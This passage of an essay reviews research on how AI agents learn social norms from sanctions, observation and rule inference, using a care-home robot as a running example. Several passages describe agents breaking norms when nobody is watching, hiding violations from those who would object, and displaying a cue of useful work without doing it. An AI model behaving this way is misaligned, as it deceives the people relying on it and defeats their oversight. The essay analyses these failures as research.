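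Then both move to home B, where residents object to every mistake they see. The robot with the built-in penalty stands on the left for all ten rounds. Its own reward function again gives it a perfect 20, but residents object ten times, and if each objection took away 3 points, its return would be −10. The other robot stands on the left once, loses 3 points, and switches to the right. It ends with 17 points, 3 fewer than a robot that knew the rule on arrival.

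Now suppose the residents are watching television during three of the later rounds, and the second robot goes back to the left side each time. Standing there gains it nothing and nobody objects, so its return is still 17, but its sanction regret rises from 1 to 4.

| Robot in home B | Return, with objections charged | Objections | Sanction regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in penalty from home A | −10 | 10 | 10 |
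| Penalty set by local verdicts | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with three unseen violations | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Knows the rule on arrival | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The second robot does well only because it is still learning. If engineers had frozen its policy when it left home A, and that policy ignored objections, it would also have queued on the left ten times. Its reward function would have registered every objection, but its behavior would not have changed. A signal set by others therefore works only if the learner keeps training or has already learned to treat objections as information.

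The example also shows why ε can't always be zero. A robot that is equally likely to land in either home, and can't watch anyone else first, will choose the wrong side half the time in the first round, for an expected loss of 1.5 points. Skipping that cup would lose it 2 points and teach it nothing, so no policy can do better. If it could first watch one resident queue or get scolded, the loss would disappear. The essay argues more generally that competence has a limit wherever the only way to learn a rule is to break it. It also hypothesizes that human norms share enough structure for newcomers to get close to that limit.

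Sanction regret can fail to measure compliance when the robot gains from violations that nobody sees. If standing on the left earns the robot an extra half point in each of the three unwatched rounds, always queuing on the right is no longer an equilibrium policy, because the robot could do better by deviating. An equilibrium policy would include the three violations, and a robot that matched it would have zero regret. Sanction regret therefore captures compliance only if the comparison policy is separately required to obey *C* throughout. A measure of competence would not fix this, because an agent that knew both the norm and the residents' viewing habits would take the extra points, and a robot that refused them would score as less competent.

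Someone also has to count the violations that nobody saw. A programmer can do this in a simulation because *C* is in the code. In a real home, it requires cameras and a person willing to judge the recordings.

### Is it still just a reward?

A sceptic can object that the second robot also has a fixed reward function, only one with more inputs. Let the state include the local norm *n* as well as the positions of the robot, the residents and the trolley. Then the single formula

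*R*((*s*, *n*), *a*) = task reward − λ · [1 if *a* violates *n* in *s*, otherwise 0]

covers home A, home B and every other home, and nobody ever has to change it. Li and colleagues set up their *NormGym* simulation in this way, with a full state that consists of the visible scene and the hidden norm.

This reduction is mathematically correct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't dispute it, since they want machines to include the penalty for wrongful actions when they assess rewards. The reduction is also useful because researchers can keep using all their existing methods for planning and learning under uncertainty.

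However, any policy that picks one action for each full history of what the learner has seen and done maximises some fixed reward, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the learner takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Being expressible as a fixed reward on a large enough state therefore can't distinguish a learner that answers to other people from one that doesn't. A better test is to change the residents' verdict while holding the scene and the action constant, and see whether the score changes. The score stays the same for the robot with the built-in penalty.

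The reduction also hides a choice about what to add to the state. Engineers could add the objections that residents voice, which microphones can record. The robot can then raise its score by queuing properly, by waiting until nobody is looking, or by wheeling the trolley into a room where nobody will complain, and the formula scores all three equally. Engineers could instead add the classification itself. Hiding then doesn't help, but no sensor measures the classification, so somebody has to estimate it. In *NormGym* the choice makes no difference because sanctions match violations exactly.

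With a weighted penalty, a system also does better by breaking the norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training on scored behaviour selects for compliance that lasts only while someone is evaluating it.

In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) take a middle position, in which the law changes which of an agent's preferences apply but not the preferences themselves. They simulated a self-driving car on a road with a solid centre line. The car stayed in its lane unless it heard a siren, in which case it crossed the line to let an emergency vehicle pass, even though other drivers honked. The car's preferences form a table with one column for ordinary driving and one for emergencies, and the siren determines which column it uses.

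This is again a reward on a larger state. The car's preference against honking is the same in both columns, but in an emergency its preference for reaching the other lane becomes strong enough to outweigh it. The simulation therefore represents the duty to give way as a larger number, whereas a lawyer would say that the duty overrides the rule about solid lines. Constant and colleagues set the preferences by hand for this one task, although they suggest that an agent could learn them from how people in a given place behave.

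Reducing norms to preferences loses more than reducing them to rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that serving several people means maximising their aggregated preferences. Suppose each resident most wants their own tea first. Adding up these preferences doesn't produce a queue, which depends on how residents respond to one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that what people prefer to do often already reflects how they expect others to react, so preferences may be a result of the norm rather than its source.

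### The dissent: a sanction is context

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, rejects the framework that both sides of this argument share. It attributes the worry about unspecified rewards to a time when researchers expected powerful AI to consist of planners and reinforcement learners. In one old example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, and it is hard to write a reward for this. But a language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody, and its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. On this view, a language model that goes wrong is more like an actor who has forgotten the part than a machine that ignores whatever its reward leaves out.

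They also doubt that a society has a shared objective for anyone to specify. People who want incompatible things live together because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models each person as having something like a language model in the brain. The network receives a description of the situation, along with relevant facts from memory, and predicts how the text continues. That continuation is the person's action. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. If her memory adds that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. Nothing in this process computes how much she would enjoy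 either fruit. In social life, the network typically predicts what someone with Alice's identity and role would do in a similar situation.

On this theory, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is socially caused information *s* that reverses which of two actions is more likely in context *c*:

*p*(*a* | *c*) > *p*(*a*′ | *c*), but *p*(*a* | *c*, *s*) < *p*(*a*′ | *c*, *s*).

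Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it across a large group made up mostly of strangers. For example, when a resident of home B remarks to the newly arrived robot, "We line up on the other side here", the probability that the robot stands on the left falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.1. This account fully explains the robot's behaviour without using λ.

Leibo and colleagues see two large differences between sanctions and reward. First, people have to learn what counts as disapproval, because it is a convention, whereas a reward is already defined as positive or negative. Second, a sanction also affects people it isn't aimed at. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it and loses nothing, but your friend now has a different idea of how prime ministers should behave.

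The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. A newly learned rule guides behaviour only when it is recalled from memory into the current context. With enough repetition, the network's weights come to encode the rule, and it guides behaviour without being recalled. This explains why people usually act appropriately without thinking and often can't say why.

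On this account, even rational choice is a norm. Listing one's options, estimating their consequences and picking the best is a script that some communities teach and enforce. Economics journals, for example, reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility. Other communities successfully follow other scripts. Expert Hadza bow makers produce effective hunting bows, but a study found that they didn't know about some of the design trade-offs, and most participants justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way".

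Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can also reproduce the effects of incentives on behaviour, since a network whose context includes the goal of maximising profit will continue with profitable actions. They prefer this theory as the simpler one because it needs only one mechanism, while rational-choice theories need a drive to maximise and a utility function that the modeller fills in by hand. They add that small changes to the modeller's numbers can dramatically change the results, and that little evidence constrains those numbers. This criticism applies to the tea-fetching robot, which waits in line if a certain objection subtracts 3 points and jumps the queue if the objection subtracts 1.

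### The rational-choice reply

Leibo and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning has difficulty learning from sanctions on other people. A defender of rational choice can begin with this case, because a Bayes-adaptive learner handles it easily. When residents scold somebody else, the robot loses no points but revises its beliefs about *C*. So a sanction can give agents information even in a theory where they maximise a number.

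Rational-choice models also predict when enforcement will fail. In the numerical example of Hadfield and Weingast's model, a joint boycott deters cheating when proper delivery costs the seller 55, but not when it costs 70. Precedent explains why people continue to punish, but a pattern-completion theorist would have to simulate many agents to find a threshold like this.

The argument from simplicity is the weakest part of the dissent. Pattern completion is one mechanism, but it relies on everything the network learned from its training text, and the argument ignores that enormous assumption. A critic could also call log *p* a utility function, because sampling an action from *p* is mathematically the same as choosing the action with the highest value of log *p*(*a* | *c*) plus suitable random noise. This "utility" would change with every remark anyone made, so the translation is as empty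 as the reward for following an arbitrary policy. If each theory can restate the other's explanations, we can choose between them only by comparing their predictions.

Some evidence supports the dissenters. In Alam and Rai's rigged experiment, players shared less when they believed their punishers received a bonus, although the material consequences were the same. A learner that cared only about money should have come to behave the same way in both groups. A rational-choice theorist can explain the difference by adding a term for disliking greedy punishers. People may well dislike them, but Leibo and colleagues object to this kind of adjustment by hand.

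Experiments on language models give less support to the theory's conjecture that newcomers to a group will adopt its existing norms. Wynn and colleagues placed a language model in a group whose members refused to share their answers unless it followed an unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol. Individual members also had harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the habits along with the rule, even when the habits included writing a sonnet before answering and a 200-word limit made copying them a disadvantage. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half for the model that had been best at picking up the rules. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The models responded to precedent without distinguishing what the group enforced from what its members happened to do. However, the only sanction was the words "No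 response", which gave the models very little context to learn from.

The kind of agent a theory is for also matters. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell assume only that agents are rational maximisers, which they count as an advantage because it requires nothing specifically human. That assumption is close to literally true of a system during reinforcement learning. A language model that predicts text fits Leibo and colleagues' description better, but developers then train it further. Leibo and colleagues observe that changing a model's weights controls its behaviour more robustly than prompting does, and one of the works they cite for this is on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model trained that way receives a user's complaint as context, and a numerical reward in training has helped determine how it responds.

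## Training on approval and punishment by other agents

An agent can learn a norm from objections to other agents' behavior as well as to its own. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; final version 2023) presents a training method based on this idea, called the Classifier Norm Model. Each agent learns from a public record of punishments to predict what its group disapproves of, and receives a bonus for punishing the same things.

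### From a public record to a motive for punishing

The setting is a Markov game with public sanctions, in which everyone knows which actions count as punishment. In the experiments, punishing means firing a short-range zapping beam. Whenever agent *i* has agent *j* in range, *i* has a sanctioning opportunity. A zap counts as disapproval (*z* = 1) and anything else as approval (*z* = 0). Each opportunity adds an entry to the record,

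(*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*),

where *c* is the context, here the image in front of *i* just before the decision. Every agent receives every entry, as if through gossip or a shared database, but agents can't see one another's rewards or policies.

Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers honking at each other. Whenever another car is within earshot, its driver has an opportunity to honk, and silence counts as approval. Real honks are ambiguous, since a driver may only be warning of danger. They avoid this ambiguity in their model by defining which events are sanctions.

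Each agent trains its own classifier Ψ, a neural network that takes in a context and outputs a probability of disapproval. The loss on one entry is the cross-entropy

*L* = −*z* ln Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) ln(1 − Ψ(*c*)).

Suppose the classifier outputs a 0.8 probability of a zap. If a zap follows, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If no zap follows, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and training changes the parameters more.

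Zaps are rare, so the training code samples up to 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch and averages the loss separately over each group. Because the two groups then count equally, the classifier's output overstates the probability of a zap. For example, if agents zap at 1 per cent of all opportunities, but at 5 per cent of those in which the target has just planted a blue berry, the ideal output for blue planters is about 0.84. The classifier therefore identifies conduct that is punished more often than average, which may not be conduct that most of the group objects to.

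The prediction then enters the agent's reward through an extra term:

Ω = +α if the agent zaps and Ψ(*c*) ≥ 0.5,
Ω = −β if the agent zaps and Ψ(*c*) < 0.5,
Ω = 0 if it doesn't zap.

So an agent gains α by punishing as the group would and loses β by punishing otherwise. These incentives apply only to enforcement, so the agent has to learn to obey the norm itself from the unpleasantness of getting zapped. People may also learn how to punish from their group. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms, the informal rules about how to punish, vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people can learn them.

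In this model, an action is a transgression only if the group has punished similar actions before. This is essentially the behavioural theory of norms that Brandom rejected, expressed as a loss function. The group can't be wrong about its own norm, although an individual agent can misjudge what the group punishes.

### Two games that start without a norm

The care-home robot joins people who already have norms, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents all start from random behaviour, so any norm has to form as they learn it.

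In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field. Agents earn 1 point for each berry they eat, or 2 if it is their preferred colour, which is red for half of them and green for the other half. All the agents score more if the field is one colour, but the best colour differs between the two halves, and each agent does better by eating while others plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so free riders are visible. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

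The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution. Apples, worth 1 point each, grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind. Again each agent prefers to let others do the work. The bonus α and penalty β were 0.2 and 0.4 in the harvest game, and 1.0 and 2.0 in the cleaning game.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained groups from 20 random starting points, or seeds, in the harvest game and 10 in the cleaning game. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties for getting zapped. In the harvest game, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average. The gains came from a change in whom agents zapped, with free riders and planters of minority colours becoming more likely targets. They can't have come from agents punishing less, because the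 number of zaps stayed about the same in the harvest game and rose in the cleaning game.

The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game, running ten seeds for each change. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had witnessed, groups still beat the baseline but did worse than with the full public record. Setting α and β both to 0.9 slightly reduced the total return. An apple is worth more than 0.9, so an agent could now profit from zapping someone its classifier approved of if that won it one more apple. Letting the classifier keep learning throughout training did the most damage. Returns rose sharply at first and then quickly fell.

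### Bad norms and forgotten ones

In some runs the field turned blue, the colour nobody prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. The bonus then strengthens the pattern, and the group gets stuck planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

The growth rule helps to explain why a blue norm can last. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix of three. If agents eat whatever ripens, a berry is worth an average of 1 point in a blue field, 1.5 in a red or green one, and 1.33 in the mix. Multiplying by the number of berries gives relative totals of 1 for blue, 1.5 for red or green, and 0.44 for the mix. The blue norm is worse than a red or green one but much better than no agreement, and a lone agent who starts planting red slows the harvest and gets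 zapped. The record of punishments does not show that a better norm was available.

The other failure can occur after punishment succeeds. Agents stop the punished behaviour, so the record gains no new examples of it. As the classifier continues to train on other entries, it may lose its ability to recognise the old offence, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and agents can then commit the offence again without being punished.

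Vinitsky and colleagues suggest another possible cause but couldn't establish which one was responsible. Agents still zap cooperative partners by accident while they explore. If zapping doesn't decline as quickly as free riding, the classifier may learn from these accidents to recommend punishing cooperators. Equal weighting would make this worse, because zaps count for half the loss no matter how few are deserved.

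They addressed this by stopping the classifier from learning after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the harvest game, while the agents' policies kept learning. This prevents forgetting, but a frozen classifier also can't adapt to later changes in what the group approves of or punishes.

Displaying the rule is another remedy, since it doesn't depend on violations occurring. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues put an "altar" displaying the approved colour, red, in the middle of the harvest field. Agents who stepped on it kept its content in memory. An agent earned a net 10 points for zapping anyone who wasn't red and lost 10 for zapping a red agent. A comparison group had the same payoffs but no altar, so its members had to infer the rule.

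Both groups had turned more than 95 per cent of the field red by halfway through an episode, but the altar group earned more from berries after subtracting penalties. Its members punished correctly more and more often over training, while agents in the hidden-rule group largely stopped punishing and left several free riders alone. But the altar doesn't solve the problem of bad norms, since the experimenters chose red, which half the agents liked no better than blue.

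In the harvest game, once the field was nearly all one colour, there was little left to plant, so agents who had done their share turned grey and looked like free riders. In early versions, they learned to keep recolouring berries to avoid this. The researchers changed the game so that agents turn grey less often when the field is nearly uniform. When a classifier relies on a visible cue, agents have a reason to display the cue whether or not the work behind it is useful. For example, if care home staff judged a robot's helpfulness by whether it was moving, the robot would learn to keep moving even when it had nothing useful to do.

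### The poisonous berry and the pointless taboo

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents invent a norm while learning to enforce it, so it is hard to tell which part is difficult. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) fixes the norm in advance and studies only how agents learn to enforce and obey it.

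Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one was responsible, which is a credit assignment problem. In populations without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Zapping an agent took 35 points from it, whether or not it was marked. The punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. Punishing therefore gains points on average only if the probability that the target is marked exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent, so agents have to learn to target marked agents. An agent that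 eats the poisonous berry and is promptly zapped has an immediate net loss of 31 points, which makes the mistake much easier to trace.

The third condition added a silly rule, an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations of twelve agents under each set of rules, with eight agents playing at a time. Both sets of rules reduced poisoning, and both eventually gave higher total returns than no rules, even though every correct punishment lost the group a net 20 points.

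Populations with both the silly rule and the useful one did better during the middle of training than those with only the useful one. The difference was significant in the fourth (p = 0.0005), fifth (p = 0.003) and sixth (p = 0.022) of ten equal stretches of training, although the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

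The proposed explanation is that a second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Agents first learn to stop zapping unmarked neighbours, then to catch marked ones, and only then to avoid forbidden berries, since they have little reason to avoid the berries until punishment is reliable. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skills whatever the offence was, so the extra practice makes the population good at punishing sooner, and agents then learn to follow the useful rule sooner.

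To test this, the researchers put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one object and stopped them from learning. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more readily early in training ate less poison later (r = −0.86). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (r = −0.46, p = 0.085), perhaps because all those populations punished a lot and ate little poison.

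These results are better evidence that agents benefit from practice with taboos than that they benefit from a taboo being pointless. If the second taboo had also been useful, it would presumably have provided the same practice and prevented some harm. The experimenters also supplied the classification and a large reward for punishing correctly, so the experiment doesn't explain why anyone would start enforcing a taboo. The advantage was temporary, and the silly rule continues to forbid a harmless berry after agents have learned to punish.

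### What pointless rules reveal about a group

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already given a different explanation of why such rules might help. It begins with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine trips, and the hunters used nine of them. One man made much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he didn't socialise with the village.

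The model extends Hadfield and Weingast's. Members of a group meet in pairs, with one member of each pair acting as a bystander. An outsider breaks a rule unless the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the other member gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. If the rule is silly, no points are at stake, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Nobody knows the true proportion of punishers, and anyone who becomes too pessimistic about it leaves the group for good.

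Each member's belief works like a tally of punishers and non-punishers. A confident member might start with a tally of 30 to 20 and a member whose confidence has been shaken with 1.2 to 0.8, so both estimate that 60 per cent of the group are punishers. After meeting two non-punishers in a row, the confident member's estimate falls only to 58 per cent, while the shaken member's falls to 30 per cent, well below the level at which staying is worthwhile. Silly rules protect against such bad luck by giving members more bystanders to observe. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member observes about ten bystanders for every interaction that concerns an important rule.

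Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each condition. Silly rules helped members learn whether enough others punished rule-breakers to make staying worthwhile. When 60 per cent of agents punished but members had become less confident that others would, about three-quarters of the groups with 90 per cent silly rules survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent punished, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster.

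All this assumes that silly rules impose little burden. When members were already confident about one another, the rules added no information, and groups with many of them shrank as enforcement became more burdensome. In the poisonous-berry experiment, by contrast, the reward for punishing was never in doubt, but agents had to learn how to punish. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for designers. If silly rules provide practice, agents don't need them after training, whereas a group that relies on them for information needs them for as long as its members can lose confidence in one another.

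### When the agents are language models

Agents trained from scratch punish at random at first. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about punishment, but the experiments of 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether they use it sensibly.

Most of them use a public goods game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in a version where four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and choose how much to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player, so contributing a point gains the group 0.6 points overall but loses the contributor 0.6. In one condition, agents could also spend 1 point to remove 3 from another agent.

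The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Part of the explanation may be that there was little to punish. Without the punishment option, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, and several gave nearly everything, whereas people usually give less over time. This left little room for punishment to raise contributions, though it could still lower them.

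Agents may also punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that higher contributors attracted more punishment at most model sizes, while the 32-billion-parameter model targeted low contributors instead. If the classifier in the Classifier Norm Model were trained on a record in which agents punish generous players, it would learn to classify generosity as an offence, and α would then reward everyone for punishing it.

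Punishment clearly worked in at least one study, *Bias Cascade* (2026), where agents with a punishment option contributed more afterwards and kept doing so without further punishment. Neither this result, which comes from one model, nor the failures can show how language models behave in general. Bin Tareaf's study used models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and much stronger ones now exist.

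Other agents seem reluctant to punish at all. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had language-model agents deliberate about rules for their own society. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members should pay to punish one another. They always left penalties to an overseer or the simulation itself, although a rule set produced by an evolutionary search did include punishment by peers. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent said it would hold back from punishing because that might start a cycle of retaliation. This fear may be misplaced, since the agents in *Static Level-k Players* showed almost no tendency to retaliate. By contrast, the agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) always punished until the researchers gave them distinct personas. If bystanders always punish or never punish, their behaviour doesn't show which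 actions they consider worse.

### Who sanctions, who watches and who enforces

An engineer who wants to train the care-home robot this way first has to decide whose objections count. Objections are better evidence of a norm when they come from people who gain nothing by objecting. In the Classifier Norm Model, any agent in range can add to the record, and agents also zap rivals to get at food. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that their classifiers may have first learned something like a rule to zap any agent that might reach the berry before you. Similarly, a resident who wants the robot's place in the queue has a reason to scold it whatever it does.

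The engineer could instead give one institution, like the altar, the authority to decide what is permitted. The robot must then recognise which institution the residents follow. *Normative Modules* (2024) placed language-model agents among several institutions with competing rules. Agents with an added component for reasoning about norms identified the authoritative institution faster than agents without one, and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed.

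Engineers must also decide who sees each sanction. A shared record gave better results than private experience, but a log of every scolding in a care home would contain much private information about residents. The log could also mislead the robot, because the model treats every missed opportunity to sanction as approval. If Mrs Hall is asleep when the robot pushes in, her silence is recorded as approval. Engineers can reduce this error by logging silence only when there is some sign that the person noticed. Chiva Gil (2026), who studies reputation among learning agents, likewise lists perfect observability among the assumptions that research still needs to relax.

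Finally, the robot may or may not enforce the norms itself. In the Classifier Norm Model, an agent's only normative motive is to enforce norms, and its punishments go into the record everyone learns from. One robot among thirty residents would have little influence on that record. A fleet of robots could amplify its own early mistakes, as happened with the blue berries. Leaving the robots' sanctions out of the training data would stop their classifiers from learning from their own judgments, though residents might still adapt to the robots.

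People may also react badly to an enforcer that receives a reward, α, for punishing. Alam and Rai's participants shared less when they knew that their punishers were paid. Whether people would see a robot's internal reward the same way is an open question.

A robot that obeys and never objects avoids these problems but may create another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider many artificial agents joining a human group and ignoring its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. People learn whether their neighbours still uphold the rules by watching how bystanders react to small violations. If more of the bystanders are machines that never react, people have less evidence that anyone would react to a serious violation.

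## Inferring norms from what others do

Sanctions appear only when somebody breaks a rule. In a care home where residents follow the rules, a robot may go weeks without seeing anyone scolded, but it can watch people comply all day. If residents keep passing up something they would otherwise want, a rule may explain why.

Suppose the shortest way from the door to the tea trolley runs between the armchairs and the television, and the robot sees five residents in turn walk round the back of the room instead. Before watching, it gives a probability of 0.1 to a rule against the shortcut. It expects people to take the shortcut 70 per cent of the time if there is no rule and 5 per cent of the time if there is one. Five avoidances in a row then have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, without the rule and 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, with it. By Bayes' rule,

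P(rule | five avoidances) = (0.1 × 0.77) / (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.97.

The robot is now nearly certain that the rule exists, without having seen anyone break it. If a sixth resident does take the shortcut, the probability falls to about 0.72 rather than to zero, because people occasionally break rules.

### Assuming that everyone else shares the rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn this way. Each agent assumes that the others know one shared set of norms for certain and pursue their own interests within it, so it can treat everyone's behavior as evidence about the same norms without working out what each individual believes. This assumption is false whenever the others are still learning the norms too.

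The agents live in a simulated world with apple orchards, a river and marked territories. An apple earns 1 point, and every action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so an agent has to clean it. Agents with different roles, such as cleaner or farmer, look different.

Each agent starts with a list of 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 0.05. Prohibitions apply at all times, such as "don't step onto a cell with an apple in someone else's territory". Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty has 20 steps to clean it. The list leaves out quus-like rules, so the agents avoid the gerrymandering problem, but they can't learn any rule that isn't on the list.

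To judge how well a rule ν explains what another agent did, the learner plans from that agent's position as if ν were in force. This gives a value *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*) for each available action, and the learner assumes that

P(*a* | *s*, ν) ∝ exp(*Q*^ν(*s*, *a*)).

Better actions are therefore more likely, but agents can still make mistakes. Breaking the norm ν lowers an action's value, so when a hungry agent walks past a neighbour's apple, the rule against taking it becomes more probable. I chose the figures of 70 and 5 per cent in the television example, but these agents calculate theirs by planning.

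Having inferred some norms, an agent subtracts an expected penalty from its reward:

*R*′ = *R* − Σ P(ν) · *C*(ν) · [1 if the action breaks ν, otherwise 0],

where *C*(ν) is how much the agent minds breaking ν. Planning with every combination of 68 rules would take too long, so the agents use one of two simpler methods. Some obey every rule whose probability is at least 0.95. Others draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obey it for a while and then draw again. An agent normally plans to collect apples while respecting the prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, it drops the apples and plans how to fulfil the obligation.

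### What the agents learned and passed on

In the first experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while agents that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the newcomer began with a list of rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world.

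The newcomer had trouble inferring the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. Its average confidence in the rule was only 0.4 at the end.

Accepting false rules was a bigger problem. By the end the newcomer had accepted 83 per cent of the norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were in force. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The other agents had appeared to follow this rule only because regular cleaning stopped the river from getting that dirty. Other false rules were near-duplicates of true ones, such as a duty to clean at a slightly different level of dirt. The newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately, so it didn't take into account that one rule already explained the evidence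 for another.

Agents collected more total reward with all five norms in force than with none, and far fewer orchards dried out. Some of the norms contributed little, however. For example, a ban on picking apples in sparse patches protected future harvests but also stopped agents from eating those apples.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next gave agents limited lifespans, with a newcomer replacing each agent that died. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. Obligations applied to particular roles, so a new cleaner had only one older cleaner to watch. These agents also resampled which rules to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through and left less evidence for the next generation.

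In the last experiment, three agents started without any norms and converged on shared ones. Each tried out rules that it partly believed were norms, and the others mistook this for compliance with an established norm. Many of the resulting norms were silly rules, such as not moving while facing east. The agents wanted to comply with whatever they believed to be a norm, so they had no reason to abandon a useless one.

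### Working backwards from a detour

Inverse constraint learning is a related method, developed by engineers, for inferring what an expert must not do. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead take the reward as known and infer which states or actions are off limits.

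They assume that an expert takes a path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = *e*^(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*,

where *R*(ξ) is the total reward along the path and *Z* adds up *e*^(*R*) over all permitted paths. Forbidding something removes paths from *Z*, which makes every remaining path more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most paths the observer expected to see, weighted by their probability, without ruling out any path that an expert took.

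Suppose the robot's model predicts that 60 per cent of walks to the trolley will pass in front of the television and 2 per cent will pass behind the piano. Ten recorded walks do neither. A ban on passing the television makes each recorded walk 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely, while a ban on going behind the piano makes all ten together only 1.2 times as likely. The algorithm adds the constraint that makes the recorded walks most likely, recalculates and looks for another. It stops when the improvement gets too small, because without a limit of this kind the best explanation would be that everything nobody did is forbidden.

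Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 100 simulated journeys across a grid, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It recovered constraints on places, actions and features of the terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Travellers heading for that goal would rarely move that way even if it were allowed, so the absence of such moves was little evidence of a ban.

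They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle served as a baseline. The algorithm inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also three constraints that didn't exist.

Scobee and Sastry's constraints include both norms, such as speed limits, and physical limits, such as those of a car's engine, and the calculation treats them alike. The robot would therefore still need to find out whether residents are unable to walk past the television or choose not to.

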